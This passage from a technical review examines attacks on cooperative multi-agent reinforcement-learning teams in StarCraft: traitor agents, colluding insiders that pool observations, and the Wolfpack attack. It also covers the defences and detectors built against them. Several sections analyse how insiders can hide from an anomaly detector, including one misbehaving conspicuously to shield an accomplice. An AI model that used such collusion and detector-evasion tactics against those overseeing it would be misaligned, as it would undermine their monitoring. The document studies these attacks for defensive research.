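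In another comparison, with eight victims and two traitors, Chen and colleagues replaced the potential-based reward with a plain novelty bonus. The traitors then stayed near the middle of the map, and the victims moved over a smaller area than under CuDA2. The CuDA2 traitors left the combat area after disrupting the victims. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that CuDA2 influences the victims more. However, the comparison relies on maps of where the units went, and victims that move over a wider area do not necessarily lose more battles.

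### Numbers and planning

The experiments vary the number of traitors. Stationary and random traitors have no plan, so any extra harm from adding a second or third one comes from numbers alone. The results for trained traitors are harder to interpret because two or more traitors train together towards one reward, and QMIX's mixing network combines their value estimates. They can develop a common plan this way, so going from one traitor to two adds both a unit and an opportunity to coordinate. Chen and colleagues did not test the same number of traitors trained separately, so their results cannot be used to measure how much of the harm comes from planning. They also describe no channel for the traitors to share their observations.

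CuDA2's advantage is clearer with two or more traitors, but this does not by itself show that the traitors collude. One traitor may do too little damage for the training method to make much difference, and two traitors that have each learned to collide with victims would disturb more of them than one, even if each ignored the other. One could test for a common plan by training two traitors separately, each beside a stationary partner, then putting them into the same battle and comparing them with a pair that trained together.

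Peng and colleagues also report that more adversaries make an attack easier, though their attackers are neutral units outside the team. They also train their attackers jointly, so the same uncertainty applies.

### Adding members and turning them

Turning existing members against a team reduces its firepower before the traitors do anything. If two of eight Marines turn, six loyal ones face eight enemies and, by Lanchester's square law, have 36/64, or 56 per cent, of the enemy's strength. If the attacker adds two traitors instead, the team still has eight loyal Marines against eight enemies.

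Peng and colleagues' objection to AMI, that the victims may fail because they have lost an ally, therefore does not apply to CuDA2. The stationary traitors also provide the idle-unit control that the AMI tests lack. An idle extra unit may help the team by drawing fire that would otherwise hit a victim. The traitors trained on the negative reward alone may have run away for this reason, since running away at least deprives the team of a decoy.

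A team member that turns traitor can also exploit what its teammates have learned to expect. Suppose two Marines in a team of eight turn traitor, and in a second case an attacker adds two traitors to a team of six. If each team faces six enemies, both cases start with six loyal Marines and two traitors against those enemies. But the loyal Marines in the first case learned to fight in a team of eight and may rely on the other two to shoot, while those in the second learned to win as six. Any additional harm in the first case would come from that difference in training. Chen and colleagues tested only the second case.

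Adding members also creates a technical difficulty. Michalski and colleagues explain that a SMAC agent's observation contains a separate block of numbers for each ally. A victim trained in a team of six has inputs for five allies and no place for a sixth. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they fitted the traitors in. If the victims could see the traitors, the unfamiliar input might have hurt their performance even when the traitors were harmless. If they could not, the harm must have come from collisions and from the enemy's response to the extra units. Chen and colleagues suggest that the traitors influenced the victims' decisions by hovering at the edge of their view, which would have been impossible in that case.

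The masking test that Gleave and colleagues used on their runner would be easier to apply here than to AMI, because hiding an added member restores the view that the victims trained with. If the win rate recovered with the traitors hidden, the traitors did their damage mainly by changing what the victims observed. If it stayed low, the more likely cause would be physical obstruction or the enemy's response to the extra units.

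## Malicious members that share what they see: the CAMA experiments

Unlike Chen and colleagues, who describe no channel between their CuDA2 traitors, Niu and colleagues let their malicious agents share what they saw during a battle. They argue that Li and colleagues overlook a realistic danger by assuming a single malicious agent, because attackers in complex systems often organise. They posted the CAMA preprint on 20 March 2026 and present it as the first study of collusive attacks in c-MARL. Its listing shows only that version and names no journal or conference, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiments.

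### What counts as a successful attack

An insider that ruins one battle but gives itself away may not get into the next. Niu and colleagues therefore define a combined measure of an attack, the adversarial efficacy function, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$E=a\,D+b\,S-c\,C$$

D is disruptiveness, the team's normal return minus its return under attack. S is stealthiness, which falls as the attackers' exposure to a detector adds up over the episode. C is the total cost to the attackers of their harmful actions. The positive weights a, b and c set how much each term counts in the attackers' objective.

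The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a loud attack has D = 10, S = 2 and C = 3, and a quiet one has D = 7, S = 6 and C = 1. With all weights equal to 1, the quiet attack scores higher, 12 to 9. If the weight on disruption is raised to 3, the loud attack scores higher, 29 to 26.

Niu and colleagues use E to compare their attacks in theory, but they never choose weights or compute it for an experiment. They report harm and exposure separately, and they measure harm by adversary reward, which does not necessarily rise and fall with D.

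### How the insiders pool their observations

In the main mode, which Niu and colleagues call Collective Malicious Agents, every insider acts harmfully at every step. A Transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others, combines all the insiders' observations into a joint summary. Each insider then chooses its action based on this summary and its own observation.

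A simpler design would concatenate the observations into one long input. Niu and colleagues reject it because it does not represent how the insiders relate to one another, for instance in position or unit type. It also works poorly when the number of insiders changes, whereas a Transformer can process a varying number of observations.

The channel lets every insider share information at every step, which loyal units in SMAC cannot do. The cost term in E covers harmful actions, not messages, and the detector in the experiments examines only agents' actions, so messages can never expose the insiders. The model therefore leaves out the risk of detection that two hijacked robots would take by exchanging sensor data over the radio.

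In the main mode, the malicious agents also share one policy network and one adversary reward during training. The total harm they cause therefore combines the effects of their number, their common plan and the information they share.

### Why more information cannot lower the best achievable damage

Theorem 1 in the CAMA preprint compares insiders that pool their observations with insiders that do not. The proof uses David Blackwell's 1953 result that if one source of information lets a decision-maker work out everything a second source would provide, the first is at least as useful in any decision problem.

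The pooled input meets this condition because it contains each insider's own observation. Since an insider can ignore the rest, every joint policy open to insiders without a channel is also open to insiders with one. If Π(own) is the first set of policies and Π(pooled) the second, the best choice from the larger set cannot be worse:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\text{pooled})}D(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi(\text{own})}D(\pi)$$

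The two sides of the inequality may be equal, as they were in the invented game when each insider's damage depended only on its own bit. The theorem gives no way to predict whether a StarCraft battle resembles that case.

It also does not cover the policies that training finds. A larger input can make learning harder because the insiders must learn which parts of it matter, so two trained insiders with a channel could do less damage than two without one.

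Finally, the proof assumes that the loyal members' policies are frozen. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, instead model the team and an adversary with an unknown objective as players in a game. When others can respond, having more information can leave a player worse off. For example, if buyers know that a dealer has inspected a used car, the dealer may be unable to sell it at a price that both sides would have accepted had neither known its condition.

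Part of the theorem holds against defenders who adapt, provided the malicious agents' objective is exactly the opposite of the team's. Sharing observations does not reduce the damage these agents can guarantee against every possible response, because they can ignore what they hear. With any other objective, this may not hold.

### Four maps and five copied attacks

Niu and colleagues used four SMAC maps, 8m, MMM, 1c3s5z and 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z. Going by SMAC's naming convention, the team on the last map has one more Zealot than the enemy. On each map they replaced two, three or four members of a frozen MAPPO team with insiders, and they ran every attack with five random seeds.

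The CAMA experiments included five attacks designed for a single attacker for comparison: AMI, IMAP, Gleave and colleagues' original method, and two later refinements of it. Each malicious agent ran its own copy of the attack, which received only that agent's observation and chose its actions independently.

Niu and colleagues do not make clear whether the copies trained together. They trained all attacks in the same framework, which suggests that the copies may have learned together from a shared reward. In that case the copies could have developed a common plan, and the main mode's lead would come mostly from the channel. If each copy trained alone, the lead would reflect both planning and sharing. It is also unclear whether the AMI copies shared an oracle, the component that chooses target actions for the victims.

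The table gives average adversary rewards. The fourth column shows the best result among the five copied attacks, often AMI's, and the last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Map | Insiders | AMI copies | Best copied attack | Pooled attack | Lead of pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 2 of 10 | 16.39 | 16.39 | 17.31 | 5.6 |
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 3 of 10 | 18.28 | 18.28 | 18.70 | 2.3 |
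| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 4 of 10 | 17.64 | 18.24 | 19.41 | 6.4 |
| 8m | 2 of 8 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 13.68 | 2.9 |
| 8m | 3 of 8 | 15.29 | 15.49 | 15.58 | 0.6 |
| 8m | 4 of 8 | 16.69 | 16.86 | 17.07 | 1.2 |
| MMM | 2 of 10 | 15.34 | 15.51 | 15.66 | 1.0 |
| MMM | 3 of 10 | 17.75 | 17.75 | 18.01 | 1.5 |
| MMM | 4 of 10 | 19.14 | 19.14 | 19.16 | 0.1 |
| 1c3s5z | 2 of 9 | 15.98 | 16.02 | 17.05 | 6.4 |
| 1c3s5z | 3 of 9 | 17.43 | 17.43 | 18.17 | 4.2 |
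| 1c3s5z | 4 of 9 | 18.59 | 18.59 | 18.87 | 1.5 |

### Numbers against pooling

The pooled attack earned the highest average reward in all twelve settings, but it beat the best copied attack by less than 2 per cent in half of them. The number of malicious agents usually made a bigger difference. Using four AMI copies instead of two raised the adversary reward by 8 per cent on the map with the extra Zealot, 16 per cent on 1c3s5z, 25 per cent on MMM and 26 per cent on 8m.

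In these results, adding a third insider improved a two-insider attack more than letting the two share what they see. On all four maps, three AMI copies, which do not share observations, outscored two insiders that do, by 2 to 13 per cent. Four copies outscored three insiders that share observations on every map except the one with the extra Zealot.

On that map, the AMI score fell from 18.28 to 17.64 when a fourth copy joined. Niu and colleagues conclude that malicious agents without coordination can interfere with one another. Separate oracles would cause such interference if they pulled the same victim in different directions. But the other four copied attacks all gained from a fourth insider on this map, so any interference was specific to AMI. The drop may also be partly chance, because it was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the four AMI copies' scores across seeds,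 which was 0.56.

Adding insiders strengthens the attack partly because it leaves the team with fewer loyal members. With four insiders on 8m, four loyal Marines face eight enemies, and by Lanchester's square law they have only a quarter of the enemies' strength. They would probably lose heavily even if the insiders stood still, but Niu and colleagues did not test this.

Niu and colleagues may have kept Li and colleagues' definition of adversary reward, which counts allied losses. If so, the insiders' own deaths also raise the score, and four insiders can add twice as many deaths as two.

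The table has no row for a single attacker, so it doesn't show how results change from one attacker to two, the point at which collusion first becomes possible. That row would also have helped connect these results to the AMI experiments, where one attacker faced the same kind of frozen team.

### What the scores leave out

Samvelyan and colleagues define the goal of SMAC as winning the largest possible share of battles, but Niu and colleagues report no win rates, and adversary reward is hard to convert into win rates. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard team reward as 10 points for each kill and 200 for a victory, before scaling. If the adversary reward treats the team's defeat similarly, a higher average could mean that the team lost more battles, or that it lost the same number with more casualties.

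The difference matters most when many insiders are present. A team that already loses every battle with two insiders cannot lose more battles with four. The adversary reward might still rise because the defeats become more lopsided, even though the practical result for the team is the same.

The scores may also be capped, because SMAC's usual scaling, which *Shapley Machine* (2025) also uses, limits the team's return to 20. Niu and colleagues do not state the scale of their adversary reward, but the highest of the 96 averages they report is 19.41. If 20 is also the limit for the attackers, no attack could have scored much above AMI's 19.14 or the pooled attack's 19.16 on MMM with four insiders.

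That gap of 0.02 is about as large as the standard deviations of the two scores. On the same map with two insiders, the pooled attack led IMAP by 0.15, while IMAP's standard deviation was 0.41. These two leads could easily be noise. On the two maps with a Colossus, most of the leads are several times the standard deviations, so they are much less likely to be noise.

A small lead could also come from tuning. Niu and colleagues list three values for each of two settings of the pooling network, but mostly single values for the copied attacks. If they selected the best combination for each map, some of the lead would come from that selection.

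According to the preprint's abstract, the collusive attacks have an "additive adversarial synergy", but the table offers little positive evidence that insiders gain more from pooling as more of them join. Such a gain would be expected to widen the lead over AMI. As the number of insiders grew, the lead instead shrank from 6.7 to 1.5 per cent on 1c3s5z and from 2.1 to 0.1 per cent on MMM, and stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent on 8m. It was largest with four insiders only on the map with the extra Zealot, where it reached 10 per cent, partly because the AMI score fell. On MMM, a ceiling effect could hide a growing benefit.

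### What the insiders could learn from one another

Niu and colleagues observe that pooling helped most on the two maps with a Colossus, and attribute this to those maps' mixed unit types and formations. The explanation is plausible, but a mixture of units is not enough to account for the pattern, because MMM, which they count among the simpler maps, also has three types of unit, and pooling added at most 1.5 per cent there.

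SMAC units may also have little to learn from one another. *SMACv2* introduces the term "meaningful partial observability" for situations where one agent observes something relevant to another's choice that the other neither knows nor can infer. This is also the condition under which a channel between insiders can help. According to the paper, SMAC has little meaningful partial observability because units see so far that most of the relevant information is available to all of them.

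*SMACv2* includes a test in which agents learned to fight without seeing the battle. Their policies received only the current time step and the agent's own identity, so each agent could learn only a schedule of actions. On the 1c3s5z map, MAPPO agents trained this way did as well as agents with normal observations. Units on that map start from the same positions every time, so an effective schedule evidently keeps working.

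The pooled attack nevertheless had one of its two largest leads on 1c3s5z. An insider may need information that an honest unit doesn't, such as whether its teammates have begun to follow it. Alternatively, the pooling network might help in ways other than sharing information, such as by giving the insiders a common signal for timing their moves or by making their joint behaviour easier to learn.

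In one experiment in the preprint, Niu and colleagues compared the full attack, which uses a Transformer to share observations, with AMI copies that share nothing and with insiders that received a plain average of all their observations. They ran it on the map with the extra Zealot and report keeping the training procedure and network size the same. Even the plain average did better than no sharing on this map, and the Transformer did better than the average, whether there were two, three or four insiders.

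A further control would keep the Transformer but feed it observations from a different battle. The insiders would then have the same network and number of inputs, but their messages would contain no information about the current battle. If their lead over unconnected insiders disappeared, that lead must have depended on the messages' content.

It would also help to repeat the test where agents really see different things. In the extended challenge in *SMACv2*, which was built for this purpose, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it when it is in range. The ordinary SMACv2 maps might not be enough, because in *AgentMixer* (2024) agents with partial views performed about as well on them as agents that received the full state, although those teams were honest.

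### Quieter attacks and how often a detector flags them

Niu and colleagues also tested two quieter modes of attack. In the first, the insiders act harmfully only part of the time. In the second, only some of them act harmfully, while the others behave normally and pass on what they see. To measure how visible the attacks were, the researchers used an existing detector that scores how unusual each agent's actions are. The loyal members did not react to its findings, so detection had no effect on the battles.

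Their measure is exposure intensity, the number of flags against insiders in an episode divided by the episode's length. For m insiders and an episode of T steps,

$$\text{exposure intensity}=\frac{F_1+F_2+\dots+F_m}{T}$$

where F₁ is the number of times the detector flags the first insider, and so on. If two insiders each draw 30 flags in a battle of 60 steps, the exposure intensity is 1.

In all twelve settings, both quieter modes had lower exposure intensity than the main mode and earned less adversary reward. The mode in which only some insiders act had the lowest exposure intensity in every setting and did the least harm of the three. Niu and colleagues then compared each quieter mode with insiders that held back at random about as often. Exposure was similar, but the random insiders did less harm. The lower exposure therefore seems to come simply from acting harmfully less often.

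The results against the copied attacks are more mixed. The quietest mode had lower exposure than AMI in all twelve settings, and lower than all five copied attacks in eight. On MMM with four insiders, its exposure intensity was 2.07, higher than every copied attack except AMI. The part-time mode had lower exposure than all five in only one setting. Each of the two modes earned more adversary reward than the best copied attack in five settings.

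The most favourable example in the preprint is 8m with three insiders, where the quietest mode cut exposure intensity by about a third compared with the least visible copied attack. That mode was also the least harmful attack in this setting, with an adversary reward of 13.95, lower than that of any of the five copied attacks.

Pooling observations did not by itself increase the malicious agents' exposure. The main mode had higher exposure than AMI in six settings and lower exposure in the other six. On the maps where it clearly led in adversary reward, it did more harm with little or no consistent increase in exposure.

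Exposure intensity tends to rise with the number of insiders because it adds up the flags against all of them. On MMM, the main mode's total rises from 1.64 with two insiders to 3.03 with four, but the average per insider falls slightly, from 0.82 to 0.76. Niu and colleagues interpret the rising total to mean that misbehaviour accumulates and is easier to catch, but these figures don't show that individual insiders became easier to catch.

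Assuming the detector can flag an agent at most once per step, it flagged each of the two insiders on MMM in about four out of five steps in the main mode and about two out of three in the quietest mode. Whether that counts as stealthy depends on how often the detector flags loyal members, which Niu and colleagues don't report. They do show that exposure depends heavily on the detector's settings. With three insiders on the map with the extra Zealot, judging behaviour over a longer stretch of the battle lowered the exposure of the same attack.

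### Longer battles give a detector more to work with

Niu and colleagues prefer exposure intensity to the usual detection rate, which is the share of time steps in which the detector flags at least one insider. They argue that the detection rate is misleading when a strong attack ends the battle early. But both measures divide by the length of the battle, so both are averages per time step. They differ when the detector flags two insiders in the same step, which the detection rate counts once and exposure intensity counts twice.

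Neither shows the total evidence that builds up over a battle. Niu and colleagues give average battle lengths only for MMM, where battles last longer under the stealthier attacks. Multiplying exposure intensity by battle length gives a rough count of flags per battle.

| Insiders on MMM | Mode | Exposure intensity | Average length (steps) | Flags per battle (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Main | 1.64 | 55.45 | 91 |
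| 2 | Part-time | 1.56 | 74.85 | 117 |
| 2 | Only some act | 1.31 | 126.95 | 166 |
| 3 | Main | 2.30 | 51.50 | 118 |
| 3 | Part-time | 1.69 | 62.00 | 105 |
| 3 | Only some act | 1.49 | 97.25 | 145 |
| 4 | Main | 3.03 | 50.15 | 152 |
| 4 | Part-time | 2.29 | 55.34 | 127 |
| 4 | Only some act | 2.07 | 95.90 | 199 |

With two insiders, the quietest mode drew about 166 flags per battle and the main mode about 91. The quietest mode also drew the most flags with three and four insiders. The part-time mode drew more flags than the main mode only with two insiders. These counts are approximate because each is the product of two averages. If longer battles tended to have fewer flags per step, the true counts for the quieter modes would be lower.

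A detector that accumulates evidence over an episode may therefore catch the quietest attack more easily. But false alarms against loyal members also add up in a longer battle, so more flags don't always mean stronger evidence. In a rough model where flags are independent from step to step, the strength of the evidence against an insider grows with the gap between its flag rate and a loyal member's, multiplied by the square root of the battle's length. Under this model, for two insiders on MMM, the quietest mode leaves stronger evidence over a whole battle than the main mode if the detector flags loyal members in less than about a third of steps, and weaker evidence if false alarms are more frequent.

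The time a defender has to respond also depends on the attack mode. The main mode ended battles on MMM after about 50 to 55 steps, so a response at step 60 would have been too late. With two insiders in the quietest mode, the average battle still had more than 60 steps left at step 60.

The longer battles also undermine the theoretical case for the quieter modes. Niu and colleagues prove that these modes score at least as high as the main mode on the combined measure E, provided the insiders leave out only harmful actions whose damage doesn't justify their exposure and cost. The proof adds up damage and exposure action by action and assumes that leaving out one action changes nothing else in the battle, so total exposure can only fall. But on MMM, holding back prolonged the battle, and total exposure appears to have risen for the quietest mode.

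Stealthiness in E depends on this total, not on the rate per step. If the approximate counts are right, the quietest mode on MMM was worse than the main mode on stealthiness and earned less adversary reward. It could still score better on E if its cost was lower, but a lower cost is doubtful with two insiders because the battles lasted more than twice as long. If every harmful action has the same cost, the quietest mode had a lower cost only if its insiders acted harmfully in fewer than about 44 per cent of their turns.

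## The Wolfpack attack and training teams against coordinated disruption

The teams in the CAMA experiments had frozen policies and had never been trained under attack. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether such training helps. Their attack disturbs the actions of one agent, then those of the teammates most likely to help it, and their training method, WALL, trains a team under this attack. They argue that earlier robust training mostly prepared teams for attacks on one agent at a time. The other agents learned to compensate for the attacked agent, but not to cope with attacks on the agents doing the compensating.

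### How the attack works

Wolfpack attacks agents' actions. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its chosen action with the one that the team's own value network assigns the lowest value. Over the next three steps, it does the same to a follow-up group of m teammates. After that, the agents' own choices take effect again.

The attacker predicts which teammates will respond to the first disturbance. It calculates how far the disturbance lowered the estimated team value, then how much one step of ordinary training, aimed at recovering that loss, would change each teammate's estimates of the value of its own actions. The m teammates whose estimates would change most form the follow-up group. A deployed team does not actually retrain during a battle, but the prediction still seems useful, since disturbing the m nearest teammates instead did less harm.

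A Transformer, the planner, helps to choose the moment. It has learned from stored battles to predict the coming states and observations. The attacker uses these predictions to estimate how much team value an attack would destroy if it began now (D₀) or at each of the next 19 steps (D₁ to D₁₉). It attacks now with probability

$$P=\frac{e^{D_0/T}}{e^{D_0/T}+e^{D_1/T}+\dots+e^{D_{19}/T}}$$

where T, the temperature, sets how strongly the estimates count. If all 20 are equal, P is 5 per cent. If D₀ exceeds the others by 1, P rises to 28 per cent at T = 0.5, the value Lee and colleagues chose, but only to 5.5 per cent at T = 10.

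The Wolfpack attacker may strike only once per battle on the 8m map and twice on MMM, for four steps each time. With the default follow-up groups of three agents on 8m and four on MMM, it can alter at most 10 actions on 8m and 26 on MMM. By comparison, two CAMA insiders could take up to 110 harmful actions in a 55-step battle on MMM. Wolfpack still cut the win rate of an ordinary QMIX team from 97.6 to 11.4 per cent on 8m and from 99.2 to 10.4 per cent on MMM.

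### One controller, several disturbed members

Wolfpack resembles a group of malicious members under one controller, because a single attacker decides how several agents act against the team in the same time steps. The attacker also has more information than CAMA's insiders could get by pooling their observations, since it has access to the full state, every agent's intended action and the team's value network.

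However, CAMA's insiders are fixed before an episode starts, while Wolfpack can disturb any team member, which afterward returns to its loyal policy. The Wolfpack attacker can therefore choose targets during the episode based on how the team is likely to react. To do this, it must be able to override any member's commands, which a policy-level attacker cannot do.

The attacker coordinates mostly by choosing which agents to disturb and when. QMIX's mixing weights are never negative, so the attacker can minimize the estimated team value by picking each disturbed agent's own lowest-valued action separately. Matching one agent's action to another's would not lower that estimate further, although in the real game some combinations may be worse than QMIX can represent.

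Averaged over six maps, Wolfpack lowered the QMIX teams' win rate from 98.7 to 39.4 per cent. EGA, a collection of trained attackers that each target one agent at a time, lowered it to 69.6 per cent. The gap is partly because Wolfpack can alter more actions. In four steps on 8m it can alter ten, while an attack on one agent can alter only four. A fairer comparison is with a version of Wolfpack that picks the m follow-up agents and the attack times at random. Lee and colleagues found that this version did less harm than the full attack on both 8m and MMM. Both versions attack groups of the same size, so the difference must come from how the full attack chooses its targets and timing, which is a kind of common plan. The study did not vary what the attacker can see, so the effect of shared information remains unmeasured.

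The results on 3m, where each side has three Marines, also suggest that the attack's strength does not depend only on how many agents it disturbs at once. Lee and colleagues say they keep m below half the number of other team members, rounded down. Taken literally, this would rule out their own defaults and leave no follow-up agent on 3m, so they probably meant "at most". In that case, the attacker disturbs only one Marine at a time on this map. The QMIX team's win rate still fell to 31.0 per cent under Wolfpack, compared with 66.5 per cent under EGA. Both figures varied considerably between training runs, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 15.5 points.

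### Practising under attack

WALL (Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL) starts with a QMIX team that has trained for a million steps without an attacker, then trains it for three million steps with Wolfpack switched on. At each step, the agents choose their actions, including occasional random ones for exploration, and the planner's estimates determine how likely an attack is to begin. If one begins, the game executes the altered action for the first agent and, over the next three steps, altered actions for the follow-up group. At all other times, it executes the agents' own choices. The team updates its value estimates from the outcome as usual, and the planner also updates, so the attacker adapts as the team changes.

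From the team's point of view, the disturbances are part of the environment. Lee and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that a team facing a fixed attacker of this kind is still solving an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so training can converge as usual. WALL's attacker is not fixed, because it bases its choices on value estimates that change as the team learns, so the proof gives some reason to expect training to work but does not guarantee it.

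In one battle on 2s3z, a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the attack began at step 6 and continued against the follow-up agents until step 9. The QMIX team lost every unit. In the WALL team, the undisturbed units moved to protect the disturbed ones, and the team won.

The table gives win rates under the Wolfpack attack, averaged over five training runs. The team in the fourth column trained under random disturbances. ROMANCE, an earlier robust method, trains a team against EGA. On the 3s_vs_3z map, three Stalkers fight three Zealots.

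| Map | Units in the team | QMIX (%) | Random training (%) | ROMANCE (%) | WALL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | 39.8 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 92.2 |
| 3m | 3 | 31.0 | 57.4 | 34.8 | 90.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| 8m | 8 | 11.4 | 40.4 | 28.6 | 83.6 |
| MMM | 10 | 10.4 | 63.6 | 48.8 | 95.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 59.2 | 68.4 | 81.2 | 98.8 |
| Average | | 39.4 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 93.4 |

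Under the Wolfpack attack, ROMANCE teams, which had trained against skilled attackers, did slightly worse on average than teams trained against random disturbances. Under EGA, the attack ROMANCE trains against, they did much better, winning 87.5 per cent of games compared with 76.9 per cent for the randomly trained teams. Training against strong attacks on single agents apparently taught them habits that Wolfpack could exploit. However, the results for random training are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 30 points on the 3m and MMM maps.

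WALL also had the highest average win rate under EGA (93.6 per cent) and under random attacks (95.9 per cent), and it did not lower the win rate when there was no attack (99.4 per cent, against 98.7 for QMIX). The attackers in the tests came from separate training runs, so the WALL teams had not practised against those exact attackers, but they had practised against the same method. This gives WALL an advantage over the other defences in the table.

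Training against a larger follow-up group helps only up to a point. On 8m, a group of three worked best. Smaller groups left the team less robust, and a group of four disrupted the team so much that learning deteriorated. Lee and colleagues did not test WALL against members that stay malicious for a whole battle, so its win rates may not hold against CAMA's insiders.

### Antagonists, hidden types and separated groups

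Other defences make different assumptions about how many members fail and whether those members work together. Some put opponents, called antagonists, inside the team during training. The antagonists stand in for failed or hostile members and try to lower the team's reward, while the protagonists are the members that do their job. Trained antagonists can also be used to test other teams.

In 2021, Phan, Belzner and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called RADAR (Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios). They criticized earlier work for fixing the number of changed agents in advance, in extreme cases leaving only one productive member. RADAR instead trains competing teams of varying size. A team of eight might face one antagonist in one episode and three in another, so its members cannot rely on a particular number of loyal teammates. Because RADAR uses value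 decomposition, as QMIX does, its training prepares a team for antagonists that share a plan, but normally not for insiders that exchange information during a battle.

The Bayesian-game method of Li, Guo and colleagues kept four Marines close to their best possible reward despite a traitor. It gives every agent a hidden type, either loyal or Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily. Loyal agents estimate their teammates' types from what they observe, so each can cooperate with teammates it trusts and protect itself against those it suspects.

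The method's assumption of at most one traitor per episode could help colluding insiders. In a hypothetical example, a loyal Marine assigns each of its three teammates a 20 per cent chance of being the traitor, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that there is none. The first teammate then retreats in a situation where traitors retreat 50 per cent of the time and loyal Marines 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this teammate is the traitor rises to 71 per cent. The chance for each of the other two falls to 7 per cent, because the model allows only one traitor. One insider could therefore misbehave conspicuously to shield an accomplice. A model that allowed two traitors would not clear the accomplice in this way, but it would have to cover many more combinations of types.

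Lee's group later took another approach in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose method goes by the abbreviation IBAL. At the start of each training episode, IBAL splits the team at random into two groups, the smaller containing at most half of the members. The attacker then tries to make the groups' behaviour independent. It measures their connection by conditional mutual information:

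$$I(o',a_1;a_2\mid\tau)=I(o';a_2\mid a_1,\tau)+I(a_1;a_2\mid\tau)$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the actions of the smaller and larger groups, o′ is what the smaller group observes next, and τ is the agents' shared history. The first term on the right measures how much the larger group's actions affect what the smaller group sees. The attacker reduces it by setting the most informative parts of the observations to zero. In training, IBAL does this to both groups, so neither can see the other. The second term measures how closely the two groups' actions match. The attacker reduces it by replacing the smaller group's actions, which it does more often as the team improves.

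IBAL's attacker therefore does nearly the opposite of an AMI insider. AMI rewards the insider for steering its victims, whereas IBAL's attacker cuts one group's influence on another. In StarCraft, it makes the smaller group retreat. The IBAL paper reports that attacks that minimise estimated value, as Wolfpack does, often make units move back and forth instead, because QMIX's value estimates are unreliable for all but the best action.

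Teams trained with IBAL learned to manage with partial cooperation. On 8m, when one Marine became vulnerable, a healthier one advanced to hold the front line. On MMM, when the attack drove the Medivac away, injured units went to it for healing and then returned to the fight. WALL teams often did well against Wolfpack, but their win rates dropped sharply under the interaction-breaking attack. Both results come from the group that designed the attack being tested, and each time the defence trained on the new attack did better. An independent comparison on an attack that neither WALL nor IBAL had trained on would be a better test.

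The experiments also disabled one or two randomly chosen units without making them hostile. Most defences then lost many more battles, which supports Peng and colleagues' objection that losing a member may explain much of the harm. IBAL teams still won 88.4 per cent of battles on 8m with one unit disabled, so seven Marines can evidently beat eight enemies most of the time if they have learned to manage without a full team.

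| Training method | Members that fail during training | Coordination among them |
|---|---|---|
| ROMANCE | One at a time | None |
| Bayesian game | At most one per episode | None |
| RADAR | A varying number | Antagonists train as a team |
| WALL | One, then a follow-up group for three steps | One controller chooses targets and timing |
| IBAL | Up to half the team | One attacker separates the groups |

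### How far robustness carries over

A defence against one kind of disturbance may not work against others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a far larger set of experiments, on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotors, traffic signals and electrical voltage control. The researchers trained teams with many different settings and exposed them to 13 disturbances, six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment. Half of the observation and action disturbances affected every agent weakly, and the other half affected a single agent more strongly. In the strong action disturbance, that agent followed a mixture of a harmful policy, weighted at 20 per cent, and its own policy.

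Li, Mao and colleagues then checked whether teams that withstood one disturbance also withstood the others. Robustness was significantly less correlated across disturbances to observations, actions and the environment than within each of these categories. It was also less correlated between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. The paper calls these pairs "uncorrelated", but its statistical tests show only that they are less correlated than pairs within a category. As an example of robustness that did not carry over, it cites the Bayesian-game method, whose teams were trained to withstand harmful actions but remained vulnerable to disturbed observations.

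WALL's results fit these findings. It did well under random attacks and EGA, which alter actions as Wolfpack does, but poorly under IBAL's attack, which also hides observations. However, the study compares ordinary teams with different configurations, so it does not directly measure how much training against one attack helps against another. It also covers disturbances to one agent and to all agents, but not to two or three members of a larger team, the case that matters most for collusion.

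Li, Mao and colleagues distinguish robustness, a team's performance during a disturbance, from resilience, its performance after the disturbance ends. They measure resilience by starting a new episode from the disturbed state with no further disturbance. Both matter against Wolfpack, because a team usually has much of the battle left to recover after a four-step strike. A team with permanent malicious insiders has no such recovery period unless its loyal members identify and exclude them.

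### Detecting insiders by their actions

A loyal member can exclude an insider only if it can tell which teammate is malicious. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) proposed a detector that needs no central observer. After the team has trained, each agent uses its own observations to learn to predict every teammate's next action. The predictors are recurrent neural networks, which can take past observations into account. A team of ten needs 90 predictors, nine for each agent.

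The detector compares the action a teammate took with the action that the predictor considered most likely:

$$z=\log\frac{p(\text{action taken})}{p(\text{most likely action})}$$

If a teammate takes the action with the highest predicted probability, z is 0. If that probability is 0.6 and the teammate instead takes an action with a predicted probability of 0.1, z is about −1.8. The detector averages z over a stretch of the episode and flags the teammate when the average falls below a threshold. Dividing by the highest probability avoids penalising a teammate merely because the situation is hard to predict.

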